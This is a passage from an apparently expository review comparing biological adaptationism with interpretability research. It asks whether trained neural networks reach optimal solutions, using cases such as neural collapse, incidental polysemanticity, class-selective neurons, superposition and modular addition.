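Gradient descent often found solutions with lower loss than collapse. In the four-layer model with ten classes, Súkeník and colleagues found ranks between 5 and 8 in the middle layers and a loss close to that of their construction. A few runs reproduced the construction's pattern exactly. They also attached four plain layers to a ResNet20, a standard image classifier, and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they placed the penalties as in the model, the ranks were 5 or 6. Low-rank solutions also appeared with ordinary penalties on all the weights, although on CIFAR-10 the penalty had to be large.

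With wide layers or a small penalty, training often ended at collapse, even though the deeper model had a solution with a lower loss under the same penalty. These runs are therefore optimization failures in the deeper model, although they match the optimum of the simplified one.

*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extended the result to cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, and examined why training still reaches collapse. For linear layers with a small penalty, Garrod and Keating proved that the loss around some collapsed solutions doesn't curve downwards in any direction, so gradient descent can easily settle there. They also counted the dimensions of the set of weights that produce each solution. As the layers get wider, the ratio of the dimension for collapse to the dimension for a solution of rank r approaches (K − 1)/r,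 where K is the number of classes. For ten classes and a rank of 5, this is 1.8. Training may be more likely to reach a larger set of weights, but the dimension of a set doesn't determine how many starting points lead to it, and Garrod and Keating call their explanation heuristic.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies how networks train with no penalty on the weights. Even without the penalty, collapse in a deep network is worse than some low-rank solutions, because low-rank layers produce larger outputs from weights of the same total size. With ten classes and three weight layers after the free activations, a solution of rank 5 can give outputs about 2.4 times as large as collapse does. Early in training, directions that start out stronger grow faster, which pushes the network towards low rank. But in a very wide network with random initial weights,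 all the relevant directions start with nearly equal strength, so the network can reach the region where collapse is stable before the differences between them become large.

This helps explain why width has opposite effects in the two problems. A wider network has a more even random initialization. On XOR, this ensures that at least one neuron responds to each input, which is necessary for training to reach the optimum. In a deep classifier, it keeps the network close to a suboptimal symmetric solution.

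Garrod and colleagues attached ReLU layers to a ResNet-20 and trained it on photographs and handwritten digits. Adding layers lowered the rank, and widening them generally raised it. On the digits, networks with lower rank tended to make more mistakes on new images. Missing the low-rank optimum of the training loss may therefore have improved some networks' accuracy, though rank and accuracy were only loosely related.

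### Residual connections change the optimum

These results concern plain layers, where each layer replaces the previous layer's output. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, so a block with zero weights passes the input on unchanged. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proved that this difference can make collapse optimal again. For residual networks and transformers with one linear layer in each MLP block and a fixed penalty on large weights, every global minimum gets closer to collapse as the number of blocks grows.

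Their one-dimensional example shows why. To multiply a signal by eᵃ using L residual blocks, each block can multiply it by about 1 + a/L. The squared weights add up to L × (a/L)² = a²/L, which shrinks towards zero as L grows. A very deep residual network can therefore rearrange its activations with almost no weight penalty. Only the penalty on the last layer still matters, as in the original simplified model, so collapse is optimal again.

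With two linear layers in each block, the saving disappears. Each weight must be about √(a/L), so the squares add up to 2a across the L blocks, whatever L is. Súkeník and colleagues could prove the result for these networks only if the penalty on the earlier layers weakens with depth. With a fixed penalty, they know that collapse is not always the limit, but the general answer is open.

They also trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks on images and film reviews, using five seeds per setting. The trained solutions came closer to collapse with greater depth, as the theory predicts for the optimum. Garrod and colleagues note that most of the networks in Papyan's original study had residual connections, and that VGG, the closest to their plain model, showed the weakest collapse.

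The original explanation may be right for many of the networks that prompted it, but the match between theory and observation was never enough to establish this. Collapse appears both in wide plain networks that have missed a better solution and in deep residual networks where it is close to optimal, and researchers can't tell these cases apart from the final activations alone. Even in a residual network, training might reach collapse because it starts from random weights. Researchers could test this by starting a deep residual network from an accurate low-rank solution. If the network moved to collapse, the usual random start could not be the whole explanation. If it stayed at low rank with a higher loss, the starting weights would matter even where collapse is optimal.

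## When does the solution have a cause other than the objective?

Random starting weights can keep a wide classifier from reaching a better solution. They can also leave features in a network that don't affect its loss, and asking what those features are for is a mistake. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused evolutionary biologists of routinely making this mistake.

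### Spandrels and other alternatives to adaptation

Their opening example was the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, where a dome rests on round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular surface under the dome, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Anyone who puts a dome on round arches gets these triangles. The artists at San Marco decorated each one with a mosaic that fits the space so well that a visitor might think the architect built the triangle to display it.

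Gould and Lewontin then listed alternatives to the assumption that selection shaped a trait directly for its use. Most have a counterpart in neural networks, though never an exact one.

The simplest cause other than the objective is chance. A gene variant can spread through a small population even if it does nothing for its carriers, and the random seed can have a similar effect in a network. But a weight that doesn't affect the loss gets no gradient and stays where it started, while gene variants that don't affect fitness keep drifting. Random batches aren't always neutral. In the copying networks of Arditi and colleagues, they helped push the weights steadily towards particular solutions, which makes their influence part of the effective objective.

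A trait can also change because selection acts on something linked to it, as when one gene affects both. Most weights in a network influence many outputs, so a step that improves the answer to one input alters the answers to others. A network's answers to inputs outside its training data are by-products of such steps. When the networks of Li and colleagues accepted or rejected the string ")(", no training example had rewarded either response. The comparison with selection is weaker for inputs that occur in training. Gradient descent calculates a separate change for every weight, so it can often remove a harmful side effect while keeping the useful effect. Selection can do this only if a suitable mutation arises.

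Sometimes selection can lead to several equally good results. The Indian rhinoceros has one horn and African rhinoceroses have two, and Gould and Lewontin saw no reason to think that one horn is better in India. Similarly, the random seed can affect which solution a network reaches. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that random variation can lead networks into separate basins of the loss, with different internal mechanisms. A species usually can't move from one fitness peak to another without passing through less fit forms. But equally good solutions in a network often form a continuous curve, such as ab = 1 in the copying network, and then even a weak extra preference can move the weights along it.

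A by-product may later acquire a use, as the spandrels did, but Gould and Lewontin argued that the later use doesn't explain its origin. Similarly, a later layer of a network can come to depend on something that an earlier layer produced by accident. The gradient then starts to maintain and reshape this by-product, so the final weights may show how it is used but not that it arose by accident. Researchers who saved the weights during training can still check whether it appeared before the later layer used it.

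One item on the list has no good counterpart in network training. Gould and Lewontin imagined a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. The mutation will spread, but the species may end up no more numerous and no better suited to its surroundings, because selection depends only on doing better than rivals. A network in ordinary training has no rivals, and any step that lowers the loss is an improvement by the only standard training uses.

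### Neutral feature or failed search?

Chance can also cause an optimization failure. The small XOR networks of Brutzkus and Globerson, for example, often miss the minimum loss because of their random starting weights. But if chance selects one of several solutions with the same loss, as in the flat-loss explanation of the weight that stopped at 0.8, optimization has succeeded. A feature that depends on the seed could come from either case, so the researcher also has to test whether a network without the feature could reach a lower loss, with every penalty included.

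Deleting a feature from a trained network doesn't show whether the objective favoured that feature, because the other weights adapted to it during training. Suppose a network's loss rises from 0.20 to 0.35 when a researcher deletes a feature, but a second network trained without the feature also reaches 0.20. The first network was using the feature, but the objective did not favour the feature over whatever the second network does instead.

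### Shared neurons with room to spare

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. These neurons make networks harder to interpret, and researchers usually explain them as an adaptation to a shortage of neurons. If the data contain more useful features than the network has neurons, some features have to share. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) works out an explanation of this kind for a toy model, in which the best allocation of capacity tends to represent the most important features separately, make less important ones share, and leave out the least important.

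Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that sharing can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, analyzes a small network that has to reproduce its input after passing it through a layer of m hidden neurons. The input has n features, with n no larger than m, and each training example contains exactly one of them. Feature i has a list of weights Wᵢ, one for each hidden neuron, and the network uses the same weights to encode the feature and to read it out again. The loss is

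Σᵢ [(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|].

The first term is small when the network reproduces the feature at full strength. The second penalizes output for feature j when only feature i is present. The third penalizes hidden activity, which pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, regardless of its size.

At the start all the weights are random, so each feature is spread thinly over all the neurons. If we ignore the other features and a constant factor, a weight of size a changes at the rate

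(1 − |Wᵢ|²)a − λ.

The first part grows with a and the second doesn't, so large weights grow while small ones shrink. If a feature has two weights left, 0.8 and 0.5, and λ is 0.07, the squares add up to 0.89. The larger weight then changes at a rate of 0.11 × 0.8 − 0.07 = +0.018, and the smaller at 0.11 × 0.5 − 0.07 = −0.015, so the smaller weight eventually reaches zero. With many neurons, the same process removes one weight after another until each feature has a single neuron, usually the one whose weight started largest.

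Nothing in this process stops two features from having their largest starting weight on the same neuron. For any given pair, the probability is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/2m.

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons this is 4.95, or about five, even though 900 neurons could remain unused.

Only about half of these collisions last. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature also activates the other's output, and the resulting error drives one or both weights to zero. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron's activity positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output sets the negative signal to zero, so the features don't interfere and both stay. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/4m, or 2.5 in the example.

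The researchers tested the formula by training networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. It predicts 64 shared neurons for the narrowest networks and 4 for the widest, and the results followed this trend, with a constant close to ¼. The formula is still only an estimate. The researchers had strong results for how one feature's weights become sparse, but couldn't yet say with confidence how that process interacts with interference between features.

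### What does sharing cost?

In this network, two features can share a neuron without increasing the loss. Suppose features i and j use the same neuron with weights 1 and −1. When feature i is present, the network correctly outputs 1 for i and ReLU(−1) = 0 for j. Each feature has one nonzero weight of the same size as it would have on its own neuron, so the activity penalty is also the same. Because the shared and unshared solutions have the same total loss, sharing is not a failure of the search.

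The tie depends on the two features never appearing together in the training data. If they did, their contributions to the shared neuron would cancel, and the network would output neither. Separate neurons would then give a lower loss, provided the activity penalty was small. Training might still not find them, because each feature's weights on unused neurons are at zero, and the penalty pushes a tiny weight down harder than the error pushes it up. The same shared neurons could therefore appear in a network trained on data with occasional overlaps, but there they would be an optimization failure. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that sharing would drop sharply, probably to zero, if features overlapped often enough. The researchers agreed that their result depends on features not overlapping, but thought this assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely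 occur together.

The report suggests separating the features afterwards by duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. If sharing is neutral, nothing pushes the features apart. Each should settle on whichever copy the noise favours, so they would end up on different copies only about half the time. A much higher success rate would suggest that sharing was a disadvantage after all.

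Network width offers another way to distinguish the two explanations. If a scarcity of neurons causes sharing, the sharing should disappear once there are as many neurons as features. Under the other explanation, Lecomte and colleagues estimate that a network with 100 features and 100 neurons would still have about 25 shared neurons, and that the expected number would fall below one only at about 2,500 neurons. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, so it is hard to say whether such a model has more neurons than features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that the cause of mixed responses cannot be determined from the responses alone. To show that a network represents more features than it has neurons, researchers have to recover that many features from its activations.

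A finding that noisier networks have more mixed neurons would not show whether those neurons are useful or incidental. Marshall and Kirchner suggest in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) that mixed neurons may be useful because a redundant code protects information from noise. But Lecomte and colleagues found that noise inside a network can also produce mixed neurons incidentally.

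### Neurons that favour one class

The shared neurons come from a toy model in which researchers can write down every solution. Class-selective neurons appear in ordinary image classifiers, where the evidence has to come from experiments. These neurons respond much more to one class of image than to others, and it is natural to assume that they help the network recognize that class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the loss. They measured the selectivity of a neuron as

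(largest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two).

A neuron that responds equally to every class has a selectivity score of 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. At 0.35, a neuron responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the others. Leavitt and Morcos could raise or lower selectivity in the whole network by rewarding or penalizing the average score during training. They did this because deleting neurons from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons.

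Networks needed much less selectivity than they normally learn:

| Network and images | Reduction in selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
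| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | By a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1% |

Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, so the selectivity had not simply moved from single neurons to combinations.

This evidence does not establish that selectivity is neutral. Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy on new images, and a penalty can improve that while making the fit to the training images worse. Raising selectivity also hurt accuracy in ResNet18 even at the weakest setting they tried, so raising it does not have the same effect as lowering it. Across twenty seeds, the average selectivity of the unpenalized ResNet18 was 0.35, with a margin of error below 0.001. Chance could still decide which neurons become selective, since averages over many neurons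 are stable, but something systematic must set the overall level.

### Is selectivity left over from early training?

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for that systematic cause by tracking selectivity during training. They trained ResNet-50, a larger classifier, for 90 passes (epochs) through ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell in the early and middle layers over the next few epochs, without disappearing. It stayed high in the last group of layers, as one would expect so close to the output.

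Deleting the most selective neurons from the early and middle layers of the trained network did less damage than deleting neurons at random. Deleting selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later, although this pattern was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. Deleting random neurons always did more damage than deleting selective ones.

The main experiment penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different points in training. A strong penalty from the beginning lowered accuracy throughout training, on both training images and new ones. When the same penalty began after one to five epochs, the network was almost as accurate as without it. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that selectivity is necessary early in training and that what remains later is a vestige. *Interpretability Creationism* similarly compares some features of trained networks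 to the human tailbone.

Their timing results are good evidence that late selectivity helps the network little. The evidence that early selectivity is necessary is weaker. When the researchers applied the penalty for only the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 epochs, so missing the early peak delayed learning but didn't prevent it. A mild penalty from the start made little difference.

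The strong penalty may also have disrupted training for reasons unrelated to selectivity. It multiplied average selectivity by 20, so a score of 0.3 would add 6 to the loss, while guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9. At the start, the penalty could have competed with the task. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also hurt performance, which is consistent with both general disruption and the paper's interpretation that networks learn about the right amount of selectivity. Applying an equally strong penalty to some unrelated property from the start would help to separate these explanations.

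Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut. Early in training, activations in the early layers closely resemble those in the last layers, and the network behaves almost like a linear one. Later layers could then pass along class information from earlier layers with little further processing. The researchers present this as speculation and say they don't know how early selectivity helps.

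### Does a by-product still depend on the objective?

An adaptationist can accept all of this and reply that by-products exist only because of what selection favoured. Mayr made a similar point about Gould and Lewontin's list. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that builders could have filled the corners under a dome in other ways, so even the spandrels of San Marco were partly a matter of choice.

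For shared neurons, the reply is correct but explains little. Features settle on single neurons because of the activity penalty. The researchers point out that without it, the weights could rotate freely and individual neurons would have no special role. But with 100 features and 1,000 neurons, any number of shared neurons from 0 to 50 gives the same minimum loss, so the objective gives no reason to expect two or three. The random starting weights determine how many neurons are shared and which features share them. The formula for the number of shared neurons doesn't include the penalty strength, λ. According to the theory, the weights become sparse in a time proportional to 1/λ, so doubling λ should roughly halve that time and leave the expected number of shared neurons about the same.

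The reply is stronger for class selectivity. If Ranadive and colleagues are right, selective neurons spread in the early layers because they lowered the loss while the rest of the network could do little with more complicated features. They later became less useful for the same objective because the surrounding layers had changed. A calculation of the best final network would miss this, but a model of how the loss falls throughout training might predict it.

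That history still needs a direct test. The published curves average over all the neurons in a layer or group of layers, so they don't show whether the neurons that are selective at the end are the ones that were selective in the first epoch. Researchers could follow individual neurons through training. They could also use a penalty to suppress the early peak, then remove the penalty and measure selectivity once the network has recovered. If selectivity returned to its usual level, something in later training would have to be producing it, rather than the early peak.

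## Which of the two uses does interpretability research make?

Ranadive and colleagues explained selective neurons as leftovers from early training without calculating how much selectivity would be best. Many of the other network studies did start from a derived optimum. Biologists use derived optima in two ways. Most assume optimality and treat a failed prediction as a clue to what their model left out, while Orzack and Sober want them to test that assumption. Interpretability researchers rarely say which they are doing, but it is usually clear from how they handle a mismatch.

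### What to ask of a study

Four questions help to classify a study:

- Did the researchers derive the optimum before they examined the network?
- What did they revise after a mismatch?
- Did they test the revision on new cases?
- Did they conclude anything about how far training optimizes in general?

A derivation made after the observation may be correct, but it had little chance of failing to match it. Researchers show which assumptions they doubted by which ones they revise. If they add a constraint and keep the assumption of optimality, they are using the optimum heuristically. The third question applies Maynard Smith's rule that the data that prompted a revision can't also confirm it. The fourth matters because researchers who test optimality should report whether it held.

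Papers don't always reveal the order in which the work happened, so some answers to the first question are approximate.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that compress many features into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct them. Superposition is their name for representing more features than there are dimensions. The network computes

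x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x lists the features, W holds the weights and b is a list of offsets. Each feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or give them weights of 1 and −1 so that they share the dimension. Sharing works perfectly unless both features are present. Suppose they are equally important and each is present with probability p. With no offsets, the loss from sharing is p²/3. If the network ignores one feature and always outputs its average, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it.

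Elhage and colleagues calculated which solution is best for a range of feature frequencies and importances, and trained networks at the same settings. Both the calculation and the trained networks switched abruptly between solutions. The agreement is impressive, but the calculation compared only three solutions chosen by hand. With three features in two dimensions, they compared four and left out the one in which all three features share the space. They had also seen superposition in trained networks before they set out to explain it.

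They trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the one with the highest loss to reduce noise. This is reasonable for learning what good solutions look like, but it hides some failures. If each run has a 10% chance of ending at a worse solution, only about 4% of the remaining runs will be failures on average.

In another experiment, five features shared two dimensions, and gradient descent often stopped at a solution that was not the best, so the researchers ran each setting several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. When all five features were equally common, the best arrangement was a pentagon. When one became about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. The researchers also plotted the losses of the other runs, which showed that the loss curves of the two arrangements cross at this point.

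These runs meet the standard for diagnosing an optimization failure, because another run of the same network had reached a lower loss. Elhage and colleagues also called it an "optimization failure" when two features that always occur together collapsed into one direction. They found that this collapse becomes the better strategy when features occur more often, so that diagnosis depends on the data.

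One departure from the prediction required no change to any assumption about training. The researchers compared the arrangements of features in larger networks to points that repel each other on a sphere. They expected each feature in some groups of five to take up 3/5 of a dimension, but measured 2/3 for three of the features and 1/2 for the other two. The three form a triangle in a plane, and the two point in opposite directions along a separate axis. The total is still three dimensions, since 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

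Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that these neat shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model. Later research supports this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that a quadratic objective can favour one large shared block where the ReLU network forms several small shapes, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles. It adds that the known geometric limits don't predict which arrangement training will produce.

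### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Addition modulo n keeps only the remainder after division by n, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does this. According to the summary in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles of the two inputs. It uses three to eight frequencies at once, where a frequency of f means that adding 1 moves the point f/n of the way around the circle.

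Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then reported a second algorithm, the "pizza", which averages two points, whereas the original "clock" adds two angles. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 and the midpoint between 1 and 5 both lie in the direction of 3, though the second is closer to the centre. All pairs that add up to 6 on the clock have their midpoints on the line through 3 and 9, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for 0 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre, but the network can use another frequency to resolve that case.

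Both groups started from trained networks and worked back to an algorithm, without deriving an optimum. Theorists studied a simpler network with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the input numbers. Andrey Gromov constructed a solution that uses every available frequency (29 when n is 59). Depen Morwani and colleagues proved that this solution maximizes the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and the best score of a wrong one.

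Trained networks of this simple kind do use all the frequencies, but the transformers used only a handful. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second hidden layer or a learned representation of the inputs sharply reduces the number of frequencies, but they don't know why.

A missing constraint is an unlikely explanation, because both changes make the network more flexible. The penalty on large weights might be responsible. In the deep classifiers that do not reach neural collapse, extra layers make the penalty smaller for a few strong directions than for many weak ones, and the same could be true of frequencies. Researchers could check this by setting the weights by hand to use all 29 frequencies and comparing the full loss, including the penalty, with that of the trained network.

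McCracken and colleagues had begun with a different prediction, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, under which remainders can identify a number. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13. The researchers expected networks to use remainders to split up addition whenever n has suitable factors. If n is 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds the same way to every sixth number, so it tracks the remainder after division by 6.

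Early results agreed with the prediction, since networks tended to learn frequencies that divide n. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that don't divide n, and the two kinds of neuron behaved alike. The researchers therefore relaxed the prediction. If n is 67, the response of a neuron with frequency 11 never repeats exactly, but it is almost equal for numbers that are six apart. The researchers call a set of numbers an approximate coset if a neuron responds similarly to all of them, and they propose that all these networks combine several approximate cosets to find the answer.

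Some claims in this revision are nearly impossible to refute. The researchers prove that any neuron with a sine-shaped response is active on an approximate coset, so this claim can fail only if the neurons' responses aren't sine-shaped. When they tested that assumption by replacing every neuron's input with fitted sine waves, accuracy stayed at 100% in ordinary networks without attention. Transformers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer.

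The prediction about the number of frequencies was riskier. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. By their formula, six frequencies give a 95% probability that the right answer wins by at least a tenth of its own score when n = 59, and nine are enough when n = 5,900. They then tested the prediction on new cases by training networks on values of n spanning several orders of magnitude, including primes and powers of two. Logarithmic curves fitted the observed numbers of frequencies closely. But the theorem shows only that few frequencies are enough, and the margin is largest with all of them, so neither result explains why trained networks end up with the number they do.

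Much the same group then re-examined the clock and the pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They proved that if sine-shaped neurons in the first layer treat the two inputs symmetrically, they can form only the pizza's disc or a torus, the surface of a ring. The clock's pattern is impossible under these assumptions.

They checked this on hundreds of networks and on the trained models Zhong's group had published. In both the published clock and pizza models, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation among first-layer neurons of one frequency, and the points formed the same disc. Networks that received the two inputs side by side formed the torus instead.

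The theorem is a good example of a successful prediction that involves no optimum. It follows from the observed shape of the neurons and a symmetry of addition, and does not depend on which pattern has the lowest loss. The researchers conclude that different architectures may learn the same kind of solution, which could be true whether or not that solution is the best.

### The studies side by side

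The table applies the four questions to these two lines of work and to six from earlier sections. Most of the eight were chosen because someone had derived an optimum, so the table can't show how common such derivations are.

| Case | Optimum derived first? | What the researchers revised | Tested on new cases? | Conclusion about how far training optimizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief updating, Piotrowski and colleagues | Yes for the final layer, but not for the middle | Added the limits of attention | Yes, partly | None |
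| Compressed computation | Yes, as a simple baseline | The objective | Yes, by removing the suspected term | None |
| In-context regression | Yes | Added a preference for simplicity | Mostly | For a few kinds of task |
| Predicting bits | Yes | The assumption that training reaches the optimum | Yes, with other starting weights and architectures | For small transformers |
| Deep neural collapse | No, the pattern came first | The optimum for deep networks, then the account of training | Yes, on standard classifiers | For several types of classifier |
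| Incidental polysemanticity | Scarcity account predicted no sharing | Added chance at the start of training | Yes, at several widths | None |
| Superposition, Elhage and colleagues | Partly | Nothing, they set inferior runs aside | No revision to test | None |
| Modular addition, McCracken and colleagues | An efficient algorithm, not an optimum | Exact remainders became approximate | Yes, on many values of n | None |

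### Mostly a heuristic

Interpretability researchers who derive an optimum mostly use it as Maynard Smith did. The clearest example is Piotrowski and colleagues, who suggest starting from the theory of optimal prediction and using it to guide the search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular calculation. They contrast this with the usual approach, in which researchers start from a behaviour and work backwards. Their method is very close to methodological adaptationism.

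The approach helped explain the odd pattern after the attention layer. But the paper also states that the network's circuits "necessarily deviate" from ideal Bayesian updating in predictable ways. Although some deviation was unavoidable, nobody showed that the network had to deviate in this particular way.

The heuristic also worked for compressed computation, where an impossibly good result exposed a mistake about the task. The researchers did not count the repaired prediction in either case as evidence that training generally finds optima. In Potochnik's terms, this is the weak use.

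Elhage and colleagues come closer to assuming what they would need to test. Researchers who describe only their best runs learn what the optimum looks like, but readers can easily take the description as an account of what training usually produces.

### When theorists test optimality

Some learning theorists do ask whether training reaches the optimum, and they report when it doesn't. One proof shows that small networks usually fail at XOR. Other results describe transformers that ignore earlier bits and wide classifiers that settle at neural collapse even though a better solution exists. Each result is about optimization in one model, like a test of one trait, and nobody has combined them into a conclusion about networks in general.

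Simon and colleagues argue that a broader theory is emerging, and they want it to make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. They leave open whether networks minimize some precise measure of complexity among the functions with low loss. If so, this would be a kind of adaptationism for networks, with complexity included in the effective objective. They say that researchers have precisely characterized the preference for low complexity only in very specific settings.

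Much of the surveyed theory predicts where training goes without evaluating whether the result is good. Gradient descent on the full dataset becomes unstable when the curvature of the loss exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. In typical networks, the curvature rises to about this limit and stays there. This prediction is accurate for many networks, and it doesn't require a curvature of 200 to be the best for anything.

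Their account of neural collapse is less careful. They describe it as the arrangement with the lowest energy under the usual classification loss and a small penalty on weights. This is true in the simplified model for which theorists first proved it, but the passage doesn't mention that collapse is not optimal in some deeper models.

### Most interpretability derives no optimum

Both uses that biologists argue about require a derived optimum, but most interpretability researchers don't calculate one. They look inside a trained network, identify a part, and change it to see what happens to the output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field as the search for explanations that concern the model itself, describe things really in it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false. On their account,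 an explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations, so even a badly suboptimal network could have a perfectly faithful explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field depends on a large assumption, which they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks use to handle new data. Like the biologist's assumption of good design, it gives researchers a reason to think the search is worthwhile. But an algorithm can be easy to understand without being close to optimal, or the reverse.

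Biderman and colleagues call most of this work "fundamentally descriptive". They object that researchers usually study one model, often at a single point in training, and ask which computations it performs instead of why those computations developed. A circuit in the small version of GPT-2 might be missing from the medium version, or from the small version trained with another seed. They also point out that researchers rarely predict anything about a model before training it. They contrast this with Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a tongue of matching length existed. Others found the moth decades later.

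Research on memorization provides an example of better practice. One group predicted in advance that a language model would be more likely to memorize text it saw late in training. The first experiments suggested that the order of the training text made no difference, but later ones with better methods supported the prediction. This was a proper forecast, and it was based on an idea about how training works, not on an optimum.

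It is fine to describe what a part of a network does, but problems can arise when researchers go on to explain why it is there. Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* compares some explanations of networks to Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots. Europeans once believed that a bird raising a cuckoo's chick was honoured to have a guest. They didn't know how the cuckoo's habit had evolved, so it was hard for them to see that the bird was being exploited. Saphra thinks a researcher who looks only at a finished network can make a similar mistake, because a pattern that looks useful may be vestigial or a side effect of training.

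Someone who says that an attention head exists to track grammar is making an optimality claim without a model. No calculation shows that tracking grammar lowers the loss more than the alternatives, so no measurement can contradict the claim. Such work doesn't use optimality in either of the two ways biologists do, but it is open to Gould and Lewontin's criticism of adaptive storytelling.

Saphra's remedy is to repeat the analysis at several points in training. Her own group had found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that handled new data differently. They suspected that runs had become trapped in separate regions of the loss, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. When they checked earlier versions of the networks, they found that those near the middle of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training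 continued, although some others moved to a better cluster. Saphra accepts that looking at training is unnecessary for simple claims about what a neuron responds to, and not enough for causal claims, which need interventions.

Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, although they too describe interpretability as "largely a qualitative science". They compare interpretability to biology and their own proposed theory to physics, and expect each to help the other. The history of modular addition supports them to some extent. Nanda's group found the circles by reverse-engineering a network, which gave theorists something definite to explain. Within about two years, other researchers had proved theorems about such networks and checked them on hundreds of new ones.

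But modular addition has a known answer and a lot of symmetry. Few questions about a language model are like that, so the example doesn't show that description will usually lead to a theory. Biderman and colleagues are probably right about most of the field, though they rely on informed judgement rather than a count of papers. The heuristic use is the most common in the much smaller group of studies that derive an optimum.

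### How to test adaptationism for networks

Orzack and Sober's proposal to count optimal traits never got started in biology. A version for networks would be much easier to carry out, because researchers can choose the tasks and repeat the training. Its thesis would be that the objective and architecture together are enough to predict most of what networks learn.

The researchers would need to choose their sample of mechanisms before training anything. Nobody has a list of all the mechanisms in a language model, but researchers can define a family of tasks and draw from it at random. They could generate fifty hidden Markov models with random probabilities, train a one-layer transformer on each, and examine how it represents the probabilities of the hidden states. The toy tasks in published papers would be a poor sample, because researchers tend to pick tasks with neat solutions. The result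 would be definite, but it would apply only to the chosen family.

Researchers would have to derive their predictions from the objective and the architecture alone. Piotrowski and colleagues' predictions of vector lengths would not count, because they relied on attention weights measured in the trained network. Researchers would also have to state in advance how close a match must be, and whether they are predicting the loss, the behaviour or the mechanism. If several mechanisms tie for the lowest loss, they can predict only that the network will learn one of them.

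Rival models matter just as much, for the reason Brandon and Rausher gave. They should include the starting weights and the order of training, and should have about as many adjustable parameters as the optimality model. Theorists have already worked out some models of this kind. In a very wide network with suitably scaled output, the weights barely change during training, and Simon and colleagues explain that one can then calculate the final function from the starting weights and the data. Networks made only of linear layers learn the strongest patterns first, so a theorist can predict what they will have learned if training stops early.

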